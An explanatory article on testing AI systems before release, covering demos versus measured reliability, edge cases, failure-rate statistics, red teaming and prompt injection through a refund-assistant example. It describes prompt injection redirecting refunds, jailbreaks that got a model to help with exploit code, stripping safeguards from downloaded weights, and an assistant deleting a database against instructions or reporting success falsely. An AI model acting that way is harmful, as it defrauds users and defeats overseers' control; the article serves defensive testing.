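# Testing AI systems before release: edge cases, deliberate misuse, and human oversight under pressure

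## What does a demonstration leave untested?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI system before releasing it or putting it to work, to decide whether to use it and on what terms. The companies that train AI models, the businesses that build products on them, outside specialists, and government bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each do some of it. For example, an online shop may want an AI assistant to answer its customers and issue refunds. Before switching it on, the shop needs to know how the assistant handles odd or dishonest requests, whether its answers are true, and whether the employee who reviews its larger refunds would spot a bad one.

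Most people first see a new AI system in a demonstration, such as a video, stage presentation or sales call, where the maker picks the task and a skilled operator runs it. An honest demonstration proves that the system can do the task at least once, with that input and that operator, which may be news for a new technology. It doesn't show how often the system fails, on which inputs, for which users, or whether anyone would notice. A test is a procedure for finding those things out. The tester chooses inputs without knowing that the system will succeed on them, decides beforehand what counts as a failure, and runs enough trials to count the failures.

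### One success and many

In June 2024 Apple presented a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, in a video at its annual developer conference. It used personal data on a user's phone to answer questions such as when their mother's flight would land, and Apple then advertised these abilities as a reason to buy the iPhone 16. In March 2025 Apple postponed them indefinitely. Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told staff that month that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025).

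Two Apple executives, Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak, denied some commentators' claim that the company had faked the video. They said in an interview that Apple had filmed "real working software", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation*. Federighi said problems arose "off the beaten path", since people can ask Siri anything and the data on their phones differs. Joswiak added that the error rate was too high. Buyers sued for false advertising, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment* (2026) reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the advertising had deceived anyone.

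Even if Apple's account is right and every frame was genuine, viewers could not tell the error rate, because a recording of one success looks the same whether the system succeeds 67% of the time or 99.9%.

An unreliable system can still produce a good demonstration if the crew can film several takes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all of them work is p^k. At Walker's lower figure of two-thirds, a film crew with three takes gets a usable one 96% of the time, while a customer who makes three requests gets three right answers only 30% of the time. For ten requests, the figure is under 2%. Even at 80%, ten requests all succeed only about 11% of the time. 9to5Mac asked how many takes Apple needed, but only Apple can answer that.

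Real systems fail more often on some tasks than on others, so a demonstrator gains as much from choosing the task as from choosing the take. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out work with software tools as well as answering questions) on a day's work in a simulated organisation, running each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time. If every task had carried the same 68.2% chance of success, those two figures would have been about 97% and 32%. Instead, the agent failed all three runs on 16% of the tasks, and its results varied between runs on another 34%. A demonstrator could have filmed a success on any of the 84%, including the 34% that the agent also failed at least once.

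One task in that unstable third had the agent act as a television programming director whose schedule change had displaced an advertiser's show. The agent did everything right on one of three simulated workdays. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved, and on one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read it. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so their percentages describe a deliberately hard set of tasks, not office work in general. But *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for an older agent that operates a computer through its screen. That agent succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks and in all ten on about 36%.

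Even an accurate success rate also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time or at random. Suppose one version of the refund assistant gets every gift-card order wrong and all other orders right, and gift cards make up a tenth of orders. Another version fails on a random tenth of attempts. Both are 90% accurate. The shop can work around the first version's failures by sending gift-card orders to an employee, but it can't do the same for random failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference. For each task, it takes the share of repeated runs that succeed, p, and computes (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the outcome never varies and 0 when half the runs succeed. Averaged over all orders, the gift-card version scores 1 and the random one 0.64.

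They call this property consistency and, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, add three more. Robustness is whether performance holds when conditions change slightly, predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its results, and safety, in their sense, is how bad the failures are. Across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability rose much less than accuracy did. Newer models have come out since, but results from Barres and colleagues in November 2026 suggest that the problem persists.

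How often a system fails and whether anyone notices are separate questions. In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken those in 2004. People outside Google caught the error in the published advertisement. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. A spokesperson said the mistake underscored "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which Google was starting that week (Bove, 2023, *A robot’s $100 billion error*). Social media users pointed out that the company could have checked the answer by googling it (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

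This was a silent error, a wrong output that looks right and triggers no warning. By contrast, everyone watching could see the failure in the 2025 live presentation of Meta's smart glasses. TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* describes how a chef tried several times to get cooking help from the glasses and gave up.

### The model, the product and the setting

"The AI" in a demonstration is usually a model, a product and a setting at once. The model is the trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces a response. The product is the model plus everything the developer has put around it. For the refund assistant, those additions are its written instructions, its access to the order database, a rule that refunds above $200 need an employee's approval, and the chat window. The setting is the people who use the product and the conditions they use it in. Customers may be angry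 or typing in a second language, and an employee may have forty approvals waiting on the first Monday after Christmas.

The model, the software and the employee can each fail while the others work. The model may misread the returns policy. The software may allow two refunds on one order even though the model read the policy correctly. The employee may approve a doubtful refund without reading it, even though the model and software correctly flagged it for approval. A test of the model alone would find only the misreading.

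Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. The model failed by ignoring an instruction, and the product failed equally by giving the assistant permission to delete the database. Testers who look only at the model will tend to recommend a better-behaved model, when changing the permissions might be cheaper and more certain to work.

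Testing a model alone also leaves out the people who will use it. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) extends testing from the model to "the combined system of models and people", because people decide what to ask, what to believe and what to do next. A model's good performance doesn't guarantee that they will make those decisions well. In an Oxford trial of medical advice, chatbots that did well alone helped ordinary users far less.

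### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, because nobody can try a system on every possible input and a sample has to stand in for the rest. The shop might collect 500 old customer messages, record the correct decision on each, and count how often the assistant agrees. This improves on a demonstration because it counts the failures, but the sample is its weak point. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to optimise for, so a developer can raise the score without improving the ability behind it. If the shop keeps adjusting the assistant until it does well on those 500 messages, the score will become a less reliable guide to how it handles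 new ones. The same paper argues that benchmarks can also underestimate systems.

An *edge case* is an input or situation that can occur in real use but is rare or at the limit of what the designers had in mind. For example, a woman writes to return a coat that her husband ordered before he died. The account is in his name, and his bank has closed the card. Her request is reasonable and made in good faith, but it may not resemble any of the 500 messages.

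A *guardrail* is a rule about what a system must not release or do and, as people tend to forget, what it must not withhold. The refund assistant must never give one customer another customer's address, and it must not refuse a refund that the shop owes. Schwartz and colleagues' test specifications include one set of information that the system must protect and another that it must deliver on request. Without the second set, an assistant could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

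In a *field test*, ordinary users pursue ordinary goals with the system in realistic conditions. The shop might open the assistant to a few hundred customers for two weeks to use for their own problems. Some will ask about two orders in one message, leave out the order number, or misunderstand a correct answer and send the parcel to the wrong address. The people who wrote the benchmark probably didn't think of all these cases, because they know how the system works.

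An *overseer* is a person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and to correct or stop them. In the shop, this is the employee who approves refunds above $200. Companies often cite the overseer as the safeguard that makes an imperfect system acceptable. That claim depends on how well the overseer does the job, which testers can check.

*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. The shop's red team might pose as customers whose parcels never arrived, claim to be the manager, or hide an instruction to the assistant in a photo of a damaged item.

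### Where red teaming came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a board war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, where independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems to find weaknesses to repair. In all these uses the red team had an opponent to imitate, and in computing it also had a fairly clear measure of success, which was whether it got into the system.

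The meaning of "red teaming" widened when the term was applied to AI. It was little known in the field before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. One definition that Majumdar and colleagues quote covers any attempt to uncover "incorrect or harmful behaviors" in a language model. This includes insults and false statements as well as security breaches, and it doesn't require an adversary. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that one target in NIST's pilot was a television guide, which volunteers tried to trick into revealing spoilers.

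Testing is harder to complete when it is defined more broadly. Kennedy and colleagues describe the aim as seeing the whole "harm surface", meaning every way a system might do damage. They take seriously the criticism that a developer's own staff cannot do this, because the team's members may be too alike and tend to work from the developer's list of harms instead of the users'.

Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams now look for more kinds of failure but test only the model by itself. They want red teams to question the whole project, from the decision to use AI at all through to the system's retirement. Their criticism of current practice seems right, and it applies to the shop, where a red team that only chats with the model will never discover the double refund. But their remedy broadens the term "red teaming" to cover most of risk management. The narrower definition, a deliberate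 attempt to cause failure, is easier to test and score, and it still allows a red team to attack the product or the overseer as well as the model.

### Four questions

A demonstration of the refund assistant leaves four questions open. How does it handle unusual inputs, such as the widow's coat? How does it respond to an attack by someone who wants money they are not owed and has all evening to try different stories? Are its replies correct and safe, or could a fluent, polite one give the wrong deadline for returns or advise a customer to do something dangerous with a faulty heater? And how do its replies affect the people who receive them, including the customer who believes the wrong deadline and the employee who has a few seconds to approve or stop a payment?

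Fixing a problem found by one test can worsen the results of another. Suppose the shop's red team gets too many false claims through, and the developers respond by making the assistant stricter. Fraud falls, but the assistant now refuses the widow, whose request has several marks of a fraudulent one (a name that does not match, a closed card, and a story that is hard to check). If the shop sends all such cases to the employee instead, the refusals stop, but the queue grows and each case gets less attention. A shop that had run only the red team's test would see the fall in fraud and count the change as an improvement.

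## How are realistic edge cases found, and how many trials are enough?

Finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different test cases. Testers look for awkward cases, such as the widow's coat, to learn how the refund assistant can fail. To estimate how often it will fail, they need a sample that resembles what customers actually send, which is mostly routine requests. If the assistant fails on 30 of 100 cases chosen for their difficulty, the shop has found faults to repair, but it can't conclude that 30% of its customers will have trouble.

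### Where edge cases come from

Past incidents are the easiest source of realistic edge cases. The shop can recreate the Replit incident by telling its assistant never to cancel an order, leaving the cancel function switched on, and having a tester beg for a cancellation. The shop's own records are even more useful. It has no customer conversations with the assistant before release, but it has years of customer emails to staff, and testers can start with the ones staff passed to a manager.

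Companies can draw on logs of real conversations with their AI products, though privacy limits who may read them. For an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the simulated users more realistic, AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations themselves, according to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026). Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis. But most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or stories about suicide, even when the user's distress was apparent, and a test that used only plain statements of intent would have missed these failures.

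Large logs contain more conversations than people can read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models assess each conversation for misuse right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and testers can turn each discovery into a test case. However, the 78% measures agreement with another automated classifier, so harms that both miss don't lower it.

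Logs contain only what people have already tried, but written requirements can lead testers to new cases, because they can test both sides of every limit. Refunds above $200 need an employee's approval, so testers try $199.99, $200 and $200.01. They also try two refunds of $150 on one order, which together exceed the limit. If the returns period is 30 days, they try the last minute of the thirtieth day for a customer in another time zone. Often the rule doesn't settle the case, and the shop has to decide what it wants. Majumdar and colleagues recommend asking people at the start of a project what the system must never do, as well as what it should do, because the answers often expose unstated assumptions.

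Safety tests should also include well-meaning users. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) separates requests for something harmful from well-intentioned requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. For the refund assistant, the equivalent is a customer who would rather repair a faulty heater than return it.

Some failures occur only when several conditions combine. Suppose testers list four payment methods, three kinds of sender (the buyer, the recipient of a gift, a relative), three states of the item, five languages, and three positions relative to the deadline. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 540 combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen cases can cover every *pair* of conditions, because each case contains ten pairs. Software testers call this pairwise testing. It can miss failures that need three conditions. For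 example, the widow's request combines an account in another name, a closed card and a dead account holder. The assistant might handle any two of these but fail on all three, and a pairwise set may not include that combination.

Changes of wording make good tests because the tester doesn't need to know the right decision in advance. A tester takes a message such as "I'd like to return these boots", rewrites it as "boots dont fit want money back", and checks that the decision stays the same. An assistant that ignores details would pass this test, so the tester should also check that changing a relevant fact changes the decision. With a 30-day return limit, for example, changing "I bought them 29 days ago" to "31 days ago" should change the decision.

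Testers can also remove information or add conflicting information. For example, a customer with two recent orders might ask for "my refund" without giving an order number. Another might quote a Christmas advertisement that promised 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30. The right response may be to ask a question or hand the case to an employee, so before running the case, testers need to write down which responses they will accept. Otherwise, a confident guess that happens to be right will look like a success.

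Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI red teaming covers only English. Translating the test set is a start, but a translated set won't include customers who switch between Spanish and English within a sentence. Dates also cause trouble, because 03/04 means 3 April to a customer in Madrid and 4 March to one in Chicago, and the difference can decide whether a return is in time.

Long conversations produce failures that single messages can't. A conversation can pass a check on its first message and turn risky later, according to *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), an episode of the software testing podcast AI in Testing Daily. Mistakes can also build up over a conversation. For example, a customer mentions at the start that her sister paid for the boots and should get the money. Thirty messages later, after a long dispute about sizes, the assistant refunds the customer instead. Testers can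 look for this by placing the same detail two, ten and thirty messages before the decision and comparing the results.

### Faults in connected software, and heavy traffic

The refund assistant depends on an order database, a payment service and a courier's tracking system, and any of them can fail mid-conversation. Testers can replace each one with a stand-in that deliberately responds slowly, returns nothing or returns wrong data. If the database returns an empty list because it is overloaded, the assistant may tell a customer that she never placed an order. If the payment service issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the assistant may issue the refund again.

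The software that runs the model is another connected part, and many businesses rent it from a hosting company. Together AI's *Security event* notified customers that some prompts sent in June and July 2026 had leaked from its hosting service. A test that examines only the assistant's replies can't detect such a leak.

The same message may even get a different answer at a busy hour. Serving software, the program that runs a model for many users, usually processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the model's calculations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests that check whether SGLang, an open-source serving program, gives the same results under different batching conditions. SGLang's mode for guaranteeing this caused an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier implementation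 by another company. The shop may well leave the mode off in live service because of the slowdown, in which case it should also leave it off in the tests.

In late November 2026, the SGLang team and the AI company Reflection AI published load tests showing a more serious fault, as part of a project called Iris. They tested safety checks, which are automated judgements of whether a user's message or the model's reply is harmful. With 64 simultaneous users and the server's standard method of clearing memory, the system dropped 18.38% of the checks, AI in Testing Daily reports. With protected memory, it ran for six hours and produced 59.95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without missing a check. A tester who typed one message at a time would probably have seen every check run in both versions.

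The harm from a dropped check depends on what the product does next. If the shop's software treats a missing score as a pass, at that rate nearly a fifth of its checks would provide no protection on the first Monday after Christmas, and customers would notice nothing unusual. If the software holds back every reply that lacks a score, customers will wait longer but the safeguard will still work. AI in Testing Daily recommends confirming that an application stops safely when a check times out or returns no score. For the shop, this means simulating its busiest expected hour and a much heavier load, and comparing the number of completed checks with the number of messages.

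### What a clean run proves

Suppose that the shop tries n messages and the assistant handles all of them correctly. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high rate. To turn this into a bound, testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

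(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but if it were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 trials would have no failures. For the shop's 500 old messages, the bound is 0.6%.

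The upper bound on the failure rate is higher if any trials fail. It is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so one failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of about 0.16%. After repairing the fault, developers need to run 3,000 new messages without a failure to bring the bound back down to 0.1%. Repeating the original messages isn't enough, because the assistant has been adjusted to fit them.

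How many trials are enough depends on how much harm a failure does and how many people will use the system. Suppose the shop expects 200,000 conversations a year. It might accept the assistant misstating a deadline in up to 200 of them, a rate of 0.1%. Supporting that rate takes 3,000 trials without a failure. The shop would not accept the same rate for giving a customer's address to a stranger, and supporting a rate below one a year would take 600,000 trials without a failure. It would do better to change the software so that the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's records, and then test that restriction directly.

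The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the shop makes its 3,000 messages by taking 100 situations and rewriting each in 30 ways. If success depends entirely on the situation, the shop has effectively run only 100 trials, and its bound is 3%. Usually, success depends only partly on the situation. With m rewrites of each situation and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n trials are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 30 rewrites and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194, and the bound is about 1.5%.

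Published safety benchmarks overlap a lot. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 192 language models on eight of these benchmarks, using statistical methods to work out what each test item measures. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could replace the full set at 1% to 3% of the cost. This makes comparing models cheaper, but it also suggests that a thousand benchmark items may supply much less than a thousand separate pieces of evidence. However, the study concerns differences between models and doesn't report how correlated a single model's results are across items.

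More trials can't make up for cases missing from the sample. If 2% of customers mix two languages in a message and the assistant fails half of them, those customers alone bring the overall failure rate to 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 English-only trials without a failure. Likewise, 3,000 successful trials on a quiet server don't bound the failure rate on a busy one. A random sample of real messages helps, but it includes too few messages from small groups to bound their failure rates tightly. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 mixed-language messages, and even if the assistant handled them all correctly, its failure rate for that group could be as high as 5%.

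### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting only passes and failures discards useful information. Two messages may both pass, even though one would lead to a wrong refund once in fifty attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use such differences to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure this by running the query many times or, when they are looking for one exact output, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that output.

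The few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often carry much of the risk, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will go as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10^−6) and the top 0.1% at least one in ten thousand (10^−4). The number in the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with every further factor of ten, to about 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The worst query in a release with 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10^−1.78, or one in 60, which is far higher than any in the test.

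Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score higher than ψ. They then fit the straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relation is approximately a straight line. Whether a model's elicitation probabilities follow that shape is something they had to check by experiment.

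Jones and colleagues did this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample instead of its top end. The average error was still 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50.

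Most of those tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword indicating such instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability that an assistant would choose a bad option on multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior when it can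 respond freely.

Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure, so fixing the failures from the few riskiest queries may not be enough.

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test. This assumption fails if customers find new uses for the product or attackers change their approach after each refusal. The method also assumes that the test is large enough to show the shape of the top end. Because the line is fitted to ten points, an unlucky sample can tilt it badly. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, on models that newer ones have since replaced. They expect the line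 to hold for releases with billions of queries, but testing that directly would be too expensive.

The shop could try a version of this by running 1,000 old messages 100 times each and recording how often each one led to a wrong refund. It could stop early on messages that never came close to causing one, since only the ten with the highest rates matter. But treating the result as a second rule of three would be misleading.

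The rule of three holds for any pattern of failures, provided that the trials are independent and representative. The forecast extends beyond the trials only by adding an assumption about the most extreme results, and its errors can be large. It is therefore a good reason to delay a release if it predicts trouble, but a much weaker reason to go ahead if it doesn't.

Developers can also search for rare failures directly, by having a program adjust its queries until one causes a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss common ones if it tries the wrong kinds of queries.

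### Scripted, model-generated and human-written cases

Scripts generate test cases by filling in templates, as with the 540 combinations of payment method, sender, item, language and deadline. These tests are cheap, and testers can repeat them exactly after every change to the product. But they don't cover cases the template's author didn't think of, and they work poorly for conversations because they can't adapt to the assistant's replies. If the assistant asks for a photo of the damage, a scripted customer moves on to the next line.

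A model playing the customer can respond to the request for a photo and repeat the conversation thousands of times. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations about matters such as learning, health and relationships. The models' rankings shifted with the age group in the scenarios, so the choice of whom to simulate can affect which model looks best. Simulated users can also be unrealistic. Transluce needed patterns from real chats to improve its simulated users, and in the Oxford trial of medical advice, results from simulated patients did not predict how real users would fare.

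People can draw on experience that templates and models lack, but they write far fewer cases. Project Iris includes 1,500 human-written conversations, among them disguised attacks and requests in the grey area between safe and harmful, according to AI in Testing Daily. They cover 15 areas of risk at four levels of severity. If the conversations were spread evenly, each combination of area and severity would have 25, and a model that handled all 25 correctly could still have a failure rate of about 11% there. All 1,500 are in English. The writers' backgrounds also limit the cases. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming have little expertise in language, culture, history or law.

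These studies covered different systems and subjects, so they don't establish which source finds the most failures for the money. The shop can reasonably combine the sources. Staff can write cases like the widow's, a model can vary and continue those cases, and scripts can cover the limits in the refund policy. To estimate how often the assistant fails, the shop should still use a random sample of real customers' messages.

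## How is deliberate misuse tested?

The shop might tolerate the refund assistant failing on one in a thousand messages from ordinary customers, because they aren't trying to make it fail. But a fraudster can search for the kind of message that works and then send it again. A misuse test therefore measures how many attempts, how much time or how much money it takes to make the system fail, as well as how often it fails.

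### Planning the attack

OWASP, a nonprofit that writes guidance on software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides the work into eight phases. Testers first plan, study the target, and map the ways in. The next two phases are the attack itself, in which they break in and try to keep their access. They then assess the damage, report it, and see to the repairs.

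Testers start by identifying a specific harm and a person who would want to cause it, because "misuse of the refund assistant" is too vague to test. The shop could name a customer who wants a refund for boots he intends to keep, and a man who wants his former partner's new address. These cases need separate tests because a safeguard that stops one man may not stop the other.

The testers then set the attacker's skill, access and budget. The dishonest customer might have no technical knowledge, one ordinary account and a free evening, which is enough for about 100 messages. A fraud ring might have a programmer and fifty accounts. For companies that make models, access can matter more than skill. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that training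 produces) can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitoring around it. A developer can't learn what that attacker could do by testing the model through a chat window.

Testers also need to agree on what counts as a violation before they start attacking. This is hardest in computer security, where defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules at Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Graders rate the user's request before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the same request look more malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working program that scans for security holes is a medium-level finding if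 the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

Scale also counts *over-refusal*, the refusal of a legitimate request, as a failure. Its testers write four requests of increasing risk on each topic and check that the model responds more cautiously as the risk rises. A similar set for the refund assistant could range from asking why large refunds take longer to asking how to split a refund so that no employee sees it.

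Testers who skip this step may end up arguing about whether an attack worked. In June 2026 Anthropic examined examples that a researcher had presented as a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with requests its safeguards should block. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic concluded some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Whether general information counts as a violation depends on the definition, and the two sides hadn't agreed on one.

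### Attacking the whole product

A model's training to refuse is usually one of several safeguards. Developers also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block the harmful ones, and they suspend suspicious accounts. Red teamers who attack only the model will report problems that the classifiers would have blocked, and will miss weaknesses in the classifiers. The shop should test the assistant with its refund rules and account checks in place, and score the model and the whole product separately. If a tester talks the assistant into promising $900 and the software then holds the payment for approval, that counts as a failure of the model, but not of the product unless the payment is approved.

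Some attackers target the assistant indirectly, through *prompt injection*. They put instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a delivery note. The agent may treat the planted text as an order from its user. For example, a customer could ask the refund assistant to check a courier's report in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the refund to a different account.

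To test for this, red teamers plant an instruction with a checkable goal in a document and give the agent an ordinary task that uses it. They then check what the agent did in the connected software, because its written reply can say that all went well even after it has moved the money. They also run the task with a clean copy of the document for comparison. Refusing the whole task would be a poor result, since the customer asked for nothing wrong. The test therefore needs separate scores for how often the agent follows planted instructions and how often it completes ordinary tasks. Suspending the customer's account doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need one. A more dependable fix is to take the decision away from the model, for example by having the software pay refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

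Results for prompt injection depend on where the agent works, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers coding, computer use and web browsing separately. (The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users.) Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of these attacks. This compares it only with Anthropic's earlier models, so a business deciding what the agent can access still needs to know how often attacks succeed.

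### Repair and retest

A successful attack is useful only if someone repairs the fault and then attacks again. The repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows this cycle, though most of the public account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around the safeguards and have Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code for exploiting one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

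Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the reported technique had given access to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and access returned on July 1.

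The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, which increases over-refusal. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, so a retest should also include variations that the repair's designers haven't seen. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and launches new rounds of automated attacks.

### How many attempts does the attacker get?

The commonest measure is the *attack success rate*. It can mean the share of single attempts that work, or the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. The two can differ enormously. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

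1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a shop's assistant resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A shop that reports only the 99% figure is describing the risk from a single attempt.

If the shop locks an account after ten suspicious messages, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls to about 10%. But a fraud ring with twenty accounts gets 200 attempts and an 87% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

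Attempts are rarely independent, and this can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose one story in 100 always works on the refund assistant and the others never do. The average success rate is again 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 stories is certain to succeed, and repeating a bad one 100 times gets nothing. Attackers also learn from refusals. In Anthropic's automated test, the attacking model can make up to 400 calls to the target, is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved the goal. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

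Two other measures describe the attacker's effort. *Expert hours* are the time a skilled red teamer needs to find an attack that works, and *attacker cost* is the money an attacker would spend to find one. Both are easier to relate to a real criminal than a percentage is. But they measure the effort of finding an attack for the first time, and once somebody publishes the method, the next attacker may need only minutes to copy it.

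### What the tests have found

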